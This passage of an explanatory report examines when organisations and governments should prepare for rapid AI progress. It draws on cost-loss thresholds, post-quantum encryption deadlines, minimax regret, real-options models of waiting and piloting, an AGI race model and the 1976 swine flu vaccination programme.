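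### Lead time against warning time

Even when the probability is above the threshold, the firm needs to act now only if the lead time is also longer than the warning time, as with the insurer deciding when to retrain its staff.

Suppose a small preparation takes six months, a large one takes three years, and the firm expects a year's warning. The firm can wait for the warning before starting the small preparation. It would have to start the large one earlier to finish in time, but rapid change isn't likely enough to justify doing so. The firm may be able to divide the large preparation into parts and start now on those that are slow but cheap, such as putting ten years of records in order.

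Organisations can only guess how much warning they will get. If Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is right, the clear evidence may already have arrived, and most preparations will take too long. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, employers will have many years of warning.

Governments have some of the longest lead times. Sarma and colleagues think that jobs policies can respond to observed effects such as layoffs and falling wages. But they add that the means of responding, including retraining capacity and money for unemployment insurance, take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waits for mass layoffs before it starts legislating will not have these in place when it needs them.

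### Mosca's inequality

The replacement of today's encryption is a large real case of acting on lead time without an agreed date. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer powerful enough to break the public-key encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets. But engineers are making progress towards one, and replacing encryption across a large organisation takes years. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality:

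*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is how many years the information must stay secret, *y* is how many years the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the organisation is already late.

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a machine exists that can decrypt them. Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (*x*), replacing the encryption takes 5 years (*y*), and the machine arrives in 12 years (*z*). A message sent in year 4 must stay secret until year 14, but the attacker can read it from year 12. The same problem affects everything the organisation sends between year 2 and year 5, when it finishes the replacement. If its secrets expired within a week, it could wait almost seven years before starting the replacement.

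Experts don't agree on *z*. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 of them. Their answers give a 28–49% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years and a 51–70% chance within 15. (Mosca runs a company that specialises in protection against quantum computers, so earlier dates are good for its business.) Given this uncertainty, the inequality gives a probability instead of a yes or no. An organisation whose *x* and *y* add up to 15 years has a 51–70% chance of being late already. For an organisation that keeps state secrets or patients' records, that is probably far above the threshold for acting.

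Officials have therefore set deadlines without waiting for agreement. The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), cites the risk that adversaries are collecting data now to decrypt later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a purchasing rule for US national security systems and a target Google has set itself. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports the plans of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, has published a three-phase plan.

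| Deadline | What should happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms | Otto |
| 2028 | British organisations have found the systems that need upgrades and made a plan | NCSC |
| 2029 | Google completes its own switch | Otto |
| End of 2030 | The most important US federal systems use new methods to agree secret keys | White House |
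| 2031 | British organisations finish high-priority upgrades | NCSC |
| End of 2031 | The same US federal systems use new digital signatures | White House |
| 2035 | British organisations complete the change for all systems | NCSC |
| After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the vulnerable methods | EconoTimes |

The sequence mostly fits the inequality. An attacker can record an encrypted conversation now and read it later, but can't forge a signature until the machine exists. For most signatures *x* is therefore close to zero, so they can safely be replaced a year after the secret keys. NIST's guidance for federal agencies gives priority to the most sensitive systems, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). The purchasing rule comes first because equipment can stay in use for many years. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant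 encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

In *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response*, HSBC recalls that when it began its quantum programme four years earlier, a widely cited estimate was that breaking RSA, a common encryption method, would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Such estimates have since fallen sharply. A bank that had waited for experts to agree before starting would have lost four years of working time.

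In the past week the replacement has also come into question. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research offers no practical way to break them, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The NCSC responded that the attack would need resources beyond any realistic future computer and that organisations should keep to its existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). A day later the agency confirmed a separate discovery affecting algorithms in use now, but declined to say which algorithms, or whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

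An organisation may therefore have less time than the quantum forecasts suggest, and one that changes its encryption early may have to change it again. The NSA now emphasises making encryption easy to replace as much as making it strong. Being able to swap algorithms quickly reduces *y*, which helps whatever *z* turns out to be.

The encryption example shows that organisations can sensibly act without an agreed date when they know the remedy, but it is weaker support for expensive AI preparations that might not work. Managers replacing encryption know what would break and have a list of approved replacements. Even the preliminary work of finding out what data and suppliers they depend on improves their security in other ways. A firm facing rapid AI progress has a much vaguer idea of what it could lose and what would help.

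### Choosing without a probability

If it rains on 40% of the days when a weather service forecast a 30% chance, the service can correct later forecasts by saying 40% whenever it would have said 30%. Nobody can correct forecasts of superhuman AI in this way, so a board may reasonably refuse to settle on any probability.

*Minimax regret* is a rule that needs no probabilities. The regret of a choice is the difference between what it cost and what the best choice would have cost in the same future. The board finds the largest regret that each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest. In the firm's case the figures, in millions of dollars, are:

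| Option | Cost if the change comes | Cost if it doesn't | Regret if the change comes | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Small preparation | 32 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Large preparation | 23 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The firm should choose the small preparation. Even if the change were almost impossible, a board that looked only at the highest possible cost would choose the large one, since $23 million is less than $32 million or $50 million. Minimax regret is less extreme because it also includes the money wasted on preparation if the change doesn't come.

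Minimax regret has two serious faults. It gives the same answer whether the probability is 1% or 60%, although at 1% the small preparation is a waste of money. Its answer can also depend on options that the firm rejects. Suppose a consultant proposes rebuilding the whole business around AI for $30 million, which would avert the entire loss and earn an extra $20 million if the change comes. The best outcome if the change comes is then a cost of $10 million, so the largest regrets become $40 million for doing nothing, $22 million for the small preparation, $18 million for the large one and $30 million for the rebuild. Under this rule, the firm should now choose the large preparation, only because the options include a rebuild that it won't carry out. Minimax regret is therefore more useful for checking a decision than for making one.

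*Robust decision making*, a method RAND researchers developed, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through many combinations of assumptions, look for what its failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

A small version can be worked out by hand. The probability of the change can be 5%, 20% or 35%, the loss $20 million, $50 million or $80 million, and the share of the loss that the small preparation averts 10%, 40% or 60%. The preparation saves more on average than it costs in 13 of the 27 combinations. Of the 14 combinations where it fails to do so, 13 have a probability of 5%, a share of 10%, or both. It fails in eight of the nine combinations with a 5% probability, and in eight of the nine with a 10% share.

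The firm can't affect how likely the change is, but it can test its preparation, perhaps by rehearsing it in one branch, and improve it if it doesn't work. The large preparation pays for itself in only one of the nine combinations of probability and loss, even if it always averts 90% of the loss.

Real studies use computer models and may simulate thousands of futures. The share of futures in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail, because an analyst could raise that share by adding bad futures or lower it by adding mild ones. The conditions that the failures have in common are more useful.

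Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. That is a good reason to write a plan for AGI arriving early, but planners still need probabilities, because when preparing for two scenarios would draw on the same money, someone has to judge which is more likely.

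### The case for acting now

People who favour early action usually argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues make this argument about governments. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and safety failures and confused regulation may follow. If it arrives in 2050 instead, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have hired experts and built ways of testing AI earlier than they needed to, but both will have been useful in the meantime.

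In the cost-loss rule, *L* is very large, *C* is modest, and the organisation recovers part of *C* whether or not rapid change comes. If half of the firm's $2 million improves its ordinary business, the net cost of the small preparation is $1 million and its threshold drops from 10% to 5%. The firm would then break even at a probability as low as the 5% assumed for the expert panel.

The economist Charles Jones estimates how much society as a whole should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. In his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the United States) on reducing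 the risk is worthwhile under most of the assumptions he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

These sums have a precedent in the Covid-19 pandemic, when, as Jones points out, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

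This is the best argument for large early spending, because it needs no unusual moral views and values lives as officials already do for other risks. But it is an argument for governments, because a single firm would pay the whole cost of its contribution to preventing a global catastrophe and receive a tiny part of the benefit.

The answer also depends heavily on *e*. The $100,000 is the value of removing a 1% risk entirely. Spending that removed only a fifth of that risk would be worth $20,000 per person, or about 1% of GDP a year for 20 years. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter by Klement, lists results from the model ranging from 5.9% of GDP, when the spending is less effective, to 29.5%, when people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Jones gathered figures for the risk itself that DT Next, an Indian newspaper, calls "estimates, or guesstimates".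 The newspaper also quotes Jones's first impression that the question was "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". The fivefold range in the model's results supports spending a substantial amount, but it is too wide for a finance ministry to set a budget.

### Does the asymmetry prove too much?

Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry can justify almost any level of precaution, because someone can defend each extra safety measure by pointing to the catastrophe it might prevent. The remedy is to test each addition separately, as the firm did with its large preparation. At a probability of 50%, the firm could defend spending $18 million against a $50 million loss, but the last $16 million, spent on top of the small preparation, would avert only another $12.5 million on average. Similarly, the first billion dollars that a government spends on testing dangerous models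 may prevent a great deal of harm, but the fiftieth is worth spending only if it prevents enough of the harm that would remain after the other 49.

A more extreme version of the problem is known as *Pascal's mugging*. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks for the victim's wallet and promises to return the next day with many times its contents. The victim is almost sure that this is a lie. But the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it has a higher expected value than keeping the wallet. The cost-loss rule can be exploited in the same way, because the threshold approaches zero as the loss grows. If someone persuaded the firm that its $2 million would avert 40% of a $50 trillion loss, the threshold would fall to one in ten million.

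The probabilities under discussion for rapid AI progress run from about 5% to 50%, so these forecasts are not a mugging of this kind. The tiny number is more likely to appear in *e*. A charity might face a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2030, have a one-in-a-billion chance of changing how it turns out, and justify its budget by multiplying that tiny chance by the number of people who might ever live. With chances that small, nobody can tell whether the charity would do good or harm. For example, a campaign for emergency controls might prevent a disaster or encourage a rival country to hurry.

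Putting a limit on *L* helps. A firm can set the limit at the value of what it owns, since it can't lose more than that, and a government can set it at what its living citizens would pay to be safer. Shulman and Thornley recommend this approach for governments in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*. Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent longtermist argument would commit governments to reducing existential risk even when this placed extreme burdens on people alive today, so a democracy could not use it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that it also gives governments a point at which to stop.

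The objection that precaution has hidden downsides is harder to answer. Sarma and colleagues list several. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Early regulation can favour rich companies over startups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and no one can count the inventions that nobody pursued. These harms are spread thinly over many people and years, so they are easier to overlook than a vivid catastrophe.

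Earnings the firm gives up in order to prepare also belong in *C*, the cost of preparing. Suppose the firm's small preparation costs $2 million in cash and takes managers away from an ordinary project that would have earned $3 million. The total cost is then $5 million, which raises the threshold to 25%. The forecaster who says 20% should now advise against the preparation, and the one who says 35% should advise for it.

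Precaution could deprive society of enormous benefits. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that summarises and extends another of Jones's models, examines how much existential risk people should accept in return for very fast economic growth. It cites a tentative estimate of a 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least a decade before 2100. If growth that fast is possible, delaying advanced AI could sacrifice more benefits than almost any other policy. However, the essay finds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI, because people then gain less from taking the risk. The asymmetry argument is therefore more convincing for measures that let people keep using beneficial AI, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, than for a long general delay.

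## When is it better to wait and learn more?

A board can often put off a decision for a year and use what it learns in the meantime, but the cost-loss rule treats the decision as now or never. Since the 1970s, economists have been working out what such a delay is worth.

### What a commitment uses up

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area whose future value as wilderness is uncertain. An owner who waits a year can still develop the land, but development permanently destroys the wilderness. Development therefore has to be worth enough more than preservation to make up for losing that choice, even if the owner doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry named this the irreversibility effect in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, and showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits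 with their averages will approve irreversible projects too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar choice, which it gives up once it builds. The lost option value is therefore a cost of building, although it never appears in the accounts.

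Suppose a firm could reorganise itself around AI at a cost of 100, in any unit of money. The reorganisation would return 180 if rapid change comes and 40 if it doesn't, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. The expected return is 110, so acting now has an expected profit of 10. A board that approves any project with a positive expected profit would go ahead.

But if the firm could wait a year and learn which future it is in, it would reorganise only if rapid change were coming. It would have a 50% chance of making 80 and a 50% chance of spending nothing, for an average of 40. Money next year is worth less than money now, so multiplying by 0.9 gives a present value of 36.

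| Choice | What the year brings | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | – | 10 |
| Wait | The truth, with no penalty for lateness | 36 |
| Wait | The truth, but lateness cuts the return from 180 to 120 | 9 |
| Wait | No information | 9 |
| Run a trial costing 5 | The truth, with the full return preserved | 31 |

Waiting is worth 36 because the reorganisation is irreversible, the evidence arrives in time and delay costs little. If the firm could undo the reorganisation and get back 92 of its 100, acting now would also be worth 36. If the year brought no information, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, because the firm would face the same gamble a year later. Waiting would also be worth 9 if competitors took the best customers in the meantime and cut the return from rapid change to 120. Waiting remains better than acting now until that return falls below about 122, a loss of almost a third.

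If acting late would not reduce the return, the trial is not worth paying for, because waiting without it is worth 5 more. If acting late would reduce the return to 120, the trial is worth about three times as much as either acting now or waiting without it.

Evidence is rarely this conclusive. Suppose the year produces a signal that is right 75% of the time, whichever future is coming. The firm goes ahead after an encouraging signal, when the average return is 145, and stops after a discouraging one, when it is 75. Waiting is then worth about 20, still twice as much as acting now. As long as lateness costs nothing, waiting is worthwhile even if the signal is right only 59% of the time.

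### Deploy, pilot or wait

AI complicates this choice because the technology keeps improving while the firm decides. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares three things a firm could do today:

- If it *deploys*, it pays the full cost, earns money at once and learns from using the system. When better models come out next year, it captures only part of the improvement, because it has built its software and procedures around the old model.
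- If it *pilots*, it pays a small amount to learn how to use AI well. It earns nothing from AI yet, and decides next year whether to deploy.
- If it *waits*, it pays nothing and learns nothing about its own operations. It also decides next year.

In the model, a year's earnings from AI equal the firm's skill at using it, *k*, multiplied by the AI's capability. Capability is *m* today and *M* next year. Nobody knows *M* yet, but its average is *μ*. With Tewari's scaling factor set to 1, the three choices are worth:

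Deploy: *km* − *I* + *δ*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + *ρ*(*μ* − *m*)]

Pilot: −*c* + *δ* × the average of max((*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)

Wait: *δ* × the average of max(*kM* − *I*, 0)

Here *I* is the cost of deployment, *c* the cost of the pilot and *δ* the discount for a year's delay. The firm gains skill *d* from deploying or *ℓ* from the pilot. An installed system captures a fraction *ρ* of next year's improvement.

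The "max" represents the firm's option to deploy next year only if that is profitable. Greater uncertainty about *M* makes piloting and waiting more valuable, because the firm benefits from the good outcomes and avoids deploying at a loss in the bad ones. It doesn't affect the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average of *M*.

Tewari's most surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason to delay. The table uses Tewari's illustrative numbers (*k* = 0.8, *m* = 1, *I* = 2, *δ* = 0.95, *d* = 0.2, *ℓ* = 0.4, *c* = 0.12) for a firm whose system would capture 60% of later improvement.

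| Expected capability next year (today = 1) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.00 | Wait |
| 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | Deploy now |
| 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.16 | Pilot |

As the firm expects more progress, it switches from waiting to deploying now, and then to running a pilot. Each extra unit of expected progress adds 0.57 to the value of deploying now. The same unit can add up to 1.14 to the value of the pilot, because a firm that deploys next year after a pilot gets the whole improvement and has more skill to apply to it.

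A firm has less reason to wait if it can easily upgrade its system. If the firm expects a capability of 1.8, it should deploy now as long as its system would capture at least 48% of later improvement. If it expects 2.4, the threshold rises to 73%. So a firm that expects fast progress should care a great deal about how easily it could swap one model for another.

A pilot is worth its cost only if what the firm learns will still be useful after the model changes. Tewari's examples of such lessons include whether the firm can lawfully use its data, which unusual cases need human judgement and how to measure the quality of the results. A polished demonstration of this year's model may teach the firm very little, even if it impresses the board.

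Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that its investments could gain or lose from the paper's themes. The mathematics can be judged separately, and the equations reproduce the published values. The weakness is in the illustrative numbers, which assume that a pilot teaches the firm twice as much as full deployment. Tewari concedes that full deployment may teach more, because it exposes the firm to real working conditions. If both taught the same amount (0.2), the pilot in the bottom row would be worth only 0.33, and the firm should deploy at once. The model also treats easy upgrades as free, although they can make a system slower, more complicated and more expensive. A firm should therefore follow the advice in the title only if it can say what its pilot will teach it.

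Tewari also gives the standard result for a firm that can wait as long as it likes. The firm should commit when the project is worth *β*/(*β* − 1) times its cost, where *β* is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *gβ* − *r* = 0

Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the growth rate of the project's value and *σ* measures how much that value swings in a year. With a discount rate of 10%, growth of 2.5% and no uncertainty, the firm should commit when the project is worth 1.33 times its cost. If the value swings by 20% a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.9 times its cost, and with swings of 40%, 2.9 times. These multiples are too high for most firms, because the formula assumes that no rival can take the opportunity.

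### Do firms hold back in practice?

Some firms seem to have delayed investment after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to Tewari, Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues found in *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026) that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI invested less after the launch. They argue that these firms were waiting because they didn't know how the technology would affect them. But the firms may also have cut investment because they expected to sell less in future, and they would have no plan to reverse those cuts later.

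*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found a different pattern in a later period. It measured firms' exposure by how their share prices moved with AI up to September 2025. Over three quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026, spending on buildings and equipment grew faster at the more exposed firms, but their research spending showed no significant difference after accounting for other characteristics.

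Both findings could be right, because three years had passed and some firms may have learned enough to stop waiting. The measures also differ. A company whose share price rises with AI may supply chips or data centres, while a workforce measure identifies firms whose employees do work that AI could do. Neither result shows whether the firms that waited did better than those that didn't.

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) built an index from newspaper articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. When this uncertainty jumps, share prices, wages and hours worked fall, but employment changes much less. Option value would predict something similar, because a firm can restore hours next month but can't easily get back a team it has dismissed.

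Reyes also suggests that uncertainty about AI changes along with the technology instead of fading like the uncertainty around an election. Reyes interprets the results this way but didn't test the idea directly. If it is correct, a firm that waits for AI to become predictable may never act, so it should decide in advance which specific question it is waiting to have answered.

### The argument that there is time

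The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for patience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Each stage between a new AI method and its widespread use has its own speed limit, so a better model doesn't automatically speed up the later stages.

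In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the lag with figures that are now out of date. Roughly 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of work hours involved it.

Slow adoption can also slow the development of the technology itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss products such as self-driving cars, whose makers can learn from failures only after they occur in real conditions. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want the products tested on them.

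*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that AGI would have no obvious moment of arrival and no immediate effect on the economy, unlike the atomic bomb, which exploded unmistakably and helped to end a war quickly. The essay therefore calls a company's declaration that it has built AGI "not an actionable event". Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make such a declaration. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to run careful experiments on their own processes and not to rush into half-finished products.

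Since then, AI has improved faster than most people forecast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more about the technology when they restate the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years.

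They also doubt that AI can yet do research on its own. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. AI could still make human researchers much faster, as METR found at Anthropic, even if it can't replace them.

The argument for waiting is strong for an employer thinking of dismissing most of its staff. The dismissals would be hard to undo, and if AI spreads slowly, the employer will see plenty of evidence before a late start becomes expensive. Better information is also worth paying for. In the worked example, a firm could pay up to 26 to learn the truth and still do no worse than by acting now. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

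However, slow organisations also need more time to prepare. If clinical trials are the bottleneck for new medicines, someone has to start reforming them years before the extra drugs arrive.

Slow change can still be hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its social effects. AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted didn't materialise. People could start confiding in chatbots without waiting for any organisation to change its procedures, so a school can't reliably estimate how much time it has from the history of factory electrification, which depended on organisations changing how they worked.

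The argument also assumes that people will keep making the important decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to hand most big decisions to AI. A company run this way might reorganise much faster than companies do now.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the largest risk to their view is that they could be wrong about AI's ability to improve itself without limit. They write that this could have some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow, so they want early-warning systems for self-improvement. So they think some evidence about capabilities should prompt action, but not a company's announcement that it has reached AGI.

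### Will the evidence come too late?

In the essay for Forethought, Ord warns against waiting for certainty because, by the time it comes, only knee-jerk responses will still be possible. In the worked example, this means that the year of waiting either brings no information or brings it after most of the return has gone.

An organisation can benefit from waiting even if it never gets certainty in time, and Ord is probably right that it won't. The firm in the example did well by waiting for a signal that was wrong a quarter of the time. Waiting would lose its advantage if the evidence were weak and the delay also reduced the return. If the signal is right 75% of the time and a late start cuts the return from 180 to 150, waiting is worth 10.1, almost the same as acting now. A slightly worse signal or a slightly longer delay would make acting now the better choice, and Ord's advice correct.

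The evidence may also arrive all at once. Many option models assume that a project's value changes smoothly, so a waiting firm can see when it is nearing the point at which investing is worthwhile. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) instead assumes that a breakthrough can suddenly raise the value of AGI research, and that a backlash or new regulation can cut it just as suddenly. The paper studies organisations trying to build AGI, but an organisation that only uses AI faces similar jumps. It may get no warning of a breakthrough, and if it commits everything right after one, it is exposed to a backlash.

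Ord's Forethought essay recommends that governments, academics and civil society put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But it also argues that slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving before then. Even if that would make the book worthless, it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's possible arrival.

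An organisation can use the same arithmetic before it cancels an apprenticeship scheme or a long research programme because of a forecast. The 80% figure assumes, though, that all of the benefit comes at the end of the five years. If the benefit is instead spread over the following 20 years, there are many more years in which AI could interrupt it.

Ord also gives a reason to postpone detailed plans. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different politicians may be in power, different companies may lead the industry and the technology itself may have changed. A government that writes detailed rules for today's leading companies may find that the rules no longer suit the situation. It can start training staff to understand AI now, because their skills will carry over more easily.

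### What competition does to the value of waiting

A firm's rivals may not wait. Tewari accounts for this by subtracting the cost of entering late from the value of a pilot or of waiting. In the bottom row of the table above, the pilot is worth 0.18 more than deploying now. If the year's delay would cost the firm more than that in lost customers, it should deploy now.

But a firm that goes second can also learn from its rivals, by seeing which projects fail and avoiding them. When a technology is uncertain enough, every competitor may hold back until it knows more. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes earlier work that calls this a "sleeping patent".

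Tan's own subject is an extreme race, in which two countries compete to deploy AGI first and a failure would ruin both. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the damage if it isn't, *I* the cost of deploying it and *S* the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second. The payoffs are:

First: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

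Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and nothing to the second. A disaster is worth −1,000 to both, and deployment takes 10 from the first country's payoff. Coming first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, while coming second is worth −200. Both are terrible, but coming first is better, so each country tries to get there before the other.

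The expected damage is 200 in both cases, so it doesn't affect a country's choice between them. Tan therefore concludes that making the disaster larger doesn't make either country more careful. In this example, the countries race whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deploying it has a positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Waiting has no value in a race like this, because a country that waits still suffers from the other's failure.

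Tan overstates how inevitable the race is. The comparison assumes that one of the two countries will deploy. If neither did, both would get zero, which is much better than −130. With these payoffs, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but a pause that both sides could verify would change what each expects the other to do. Tan agrees that, early in a race, reliable monitoring could restore the value of waiting. But close to the end, monitoring could make things worse, because a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

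Sharing the prize would also help. If the second country got half the value, neither would gain by being first. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys first pay for any disaster, but this is less practical because nobody could pay damages on the scale of a global catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, Tan's equations imply that the threshold for racing rises to 262.5 only if the winner is liable for the full 1,000. (The paper's formula for this liability gives zero, which doesn't follow from its equations.)

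Few organisations that buy AI are in a race like this. If a rival insurer automates its claims first, it may win some customers, but not all of them. If the rival's system starts rejecting valid claims, the rival bears the consequences and the slower insurer may gain customers. Competition is therefore a reason for an insurer to run its trial sooner, perhaps this year instead of next, but not to skip it. AI developers have much stronger reasons to hurry than their customers do, and a customer should remember this when a developer tells it not to fall behind.

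### When doing nothing closes options

Arrow and Fisher's landowner could safely wait because the wilderness would still be there the next year if nobody built on it. In other cases, waiting removes options. For example, a government deciding whether to close a power station early faces a partly irreversible choice either way, because it can't recover the money lost by closing the station or easily remove the carbon dioxide emitted by keeping it running.

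AI creates the same difficulty. Suppose an insurer stops hiring trainee claims handlers until it knows what AI will be able to do. This looks like waiting and saves money every year, but the experienced handlers keep retiring. After ten years, the insurer may have nobody who can handle a disputed injury claim or tell when the AI has made a mistake, and it will have committed itself to automation without deciding to. Likewise, if a regulator waits while a product spreads, millions of people may come to depend on it, making restrictions much harder to introduce than at the start.

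In the worked example, waiting was worth 36, assuming the firm could still reorganise a year later. If the opportunity has a probability *h* of disappearing, waiting is worth only 36 × (1 − *h*). Acting now is better when *h* is above 72%, so a small risk of losing the opportunity is a poor reason to commit everything today.

It can be a good reason to spend a little. If the firm could pay 5 to keep the opportunity open until next year, the payment would be worthwhile whenever *h* was above 14%. The insurer could do this by taking on a few trainees each year while it tests AI on simple claims. It would waste some salaries if AI took over the work, but otherwise it would still have people who know how to settle a claim.

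## What did earlier false alarms and missed warnings cost?

An insurer that keeps hiring trainees will waste some salaries if AI takes over the trainees' work. Governments and firms have made much larger mistakes by acting on wrong forecasts or ignoring correct ones, and in a few cases the cost is roughly known.

### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill, and one died after refusing hospital care and going on an overnight hike. Laboratory tests found swine flu, which experts linked to the 1918 pandemic that killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the US health secretary, counts 13 sick men and up to 500 infected recruits. Searches across the United States and abroad found no other human outbreak.

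The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued over those figures in the meeting. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, asked what the probability was, and an official replied that it was unknown. Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", which would have made it twice as deadly as the 1918 pandemic. He was now presenting as certain a pandemic that most of the advisers had thought unlikely five days earlier.

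President Ford announced that month that the government would vaccinate everyone, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination started only on 1 October, partly because insurers would not cover the manufacturers until Congress made the government responsible for claims. In the next ten weeks more than 40 million people had the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death.

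*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) found 1,098 cases of the syndrome between October and January, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. It estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or almost 400 in all. A 2024 review, *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, gives a lower rate, which implies 200 to 240 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 20 deaths. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, mentions about 30.

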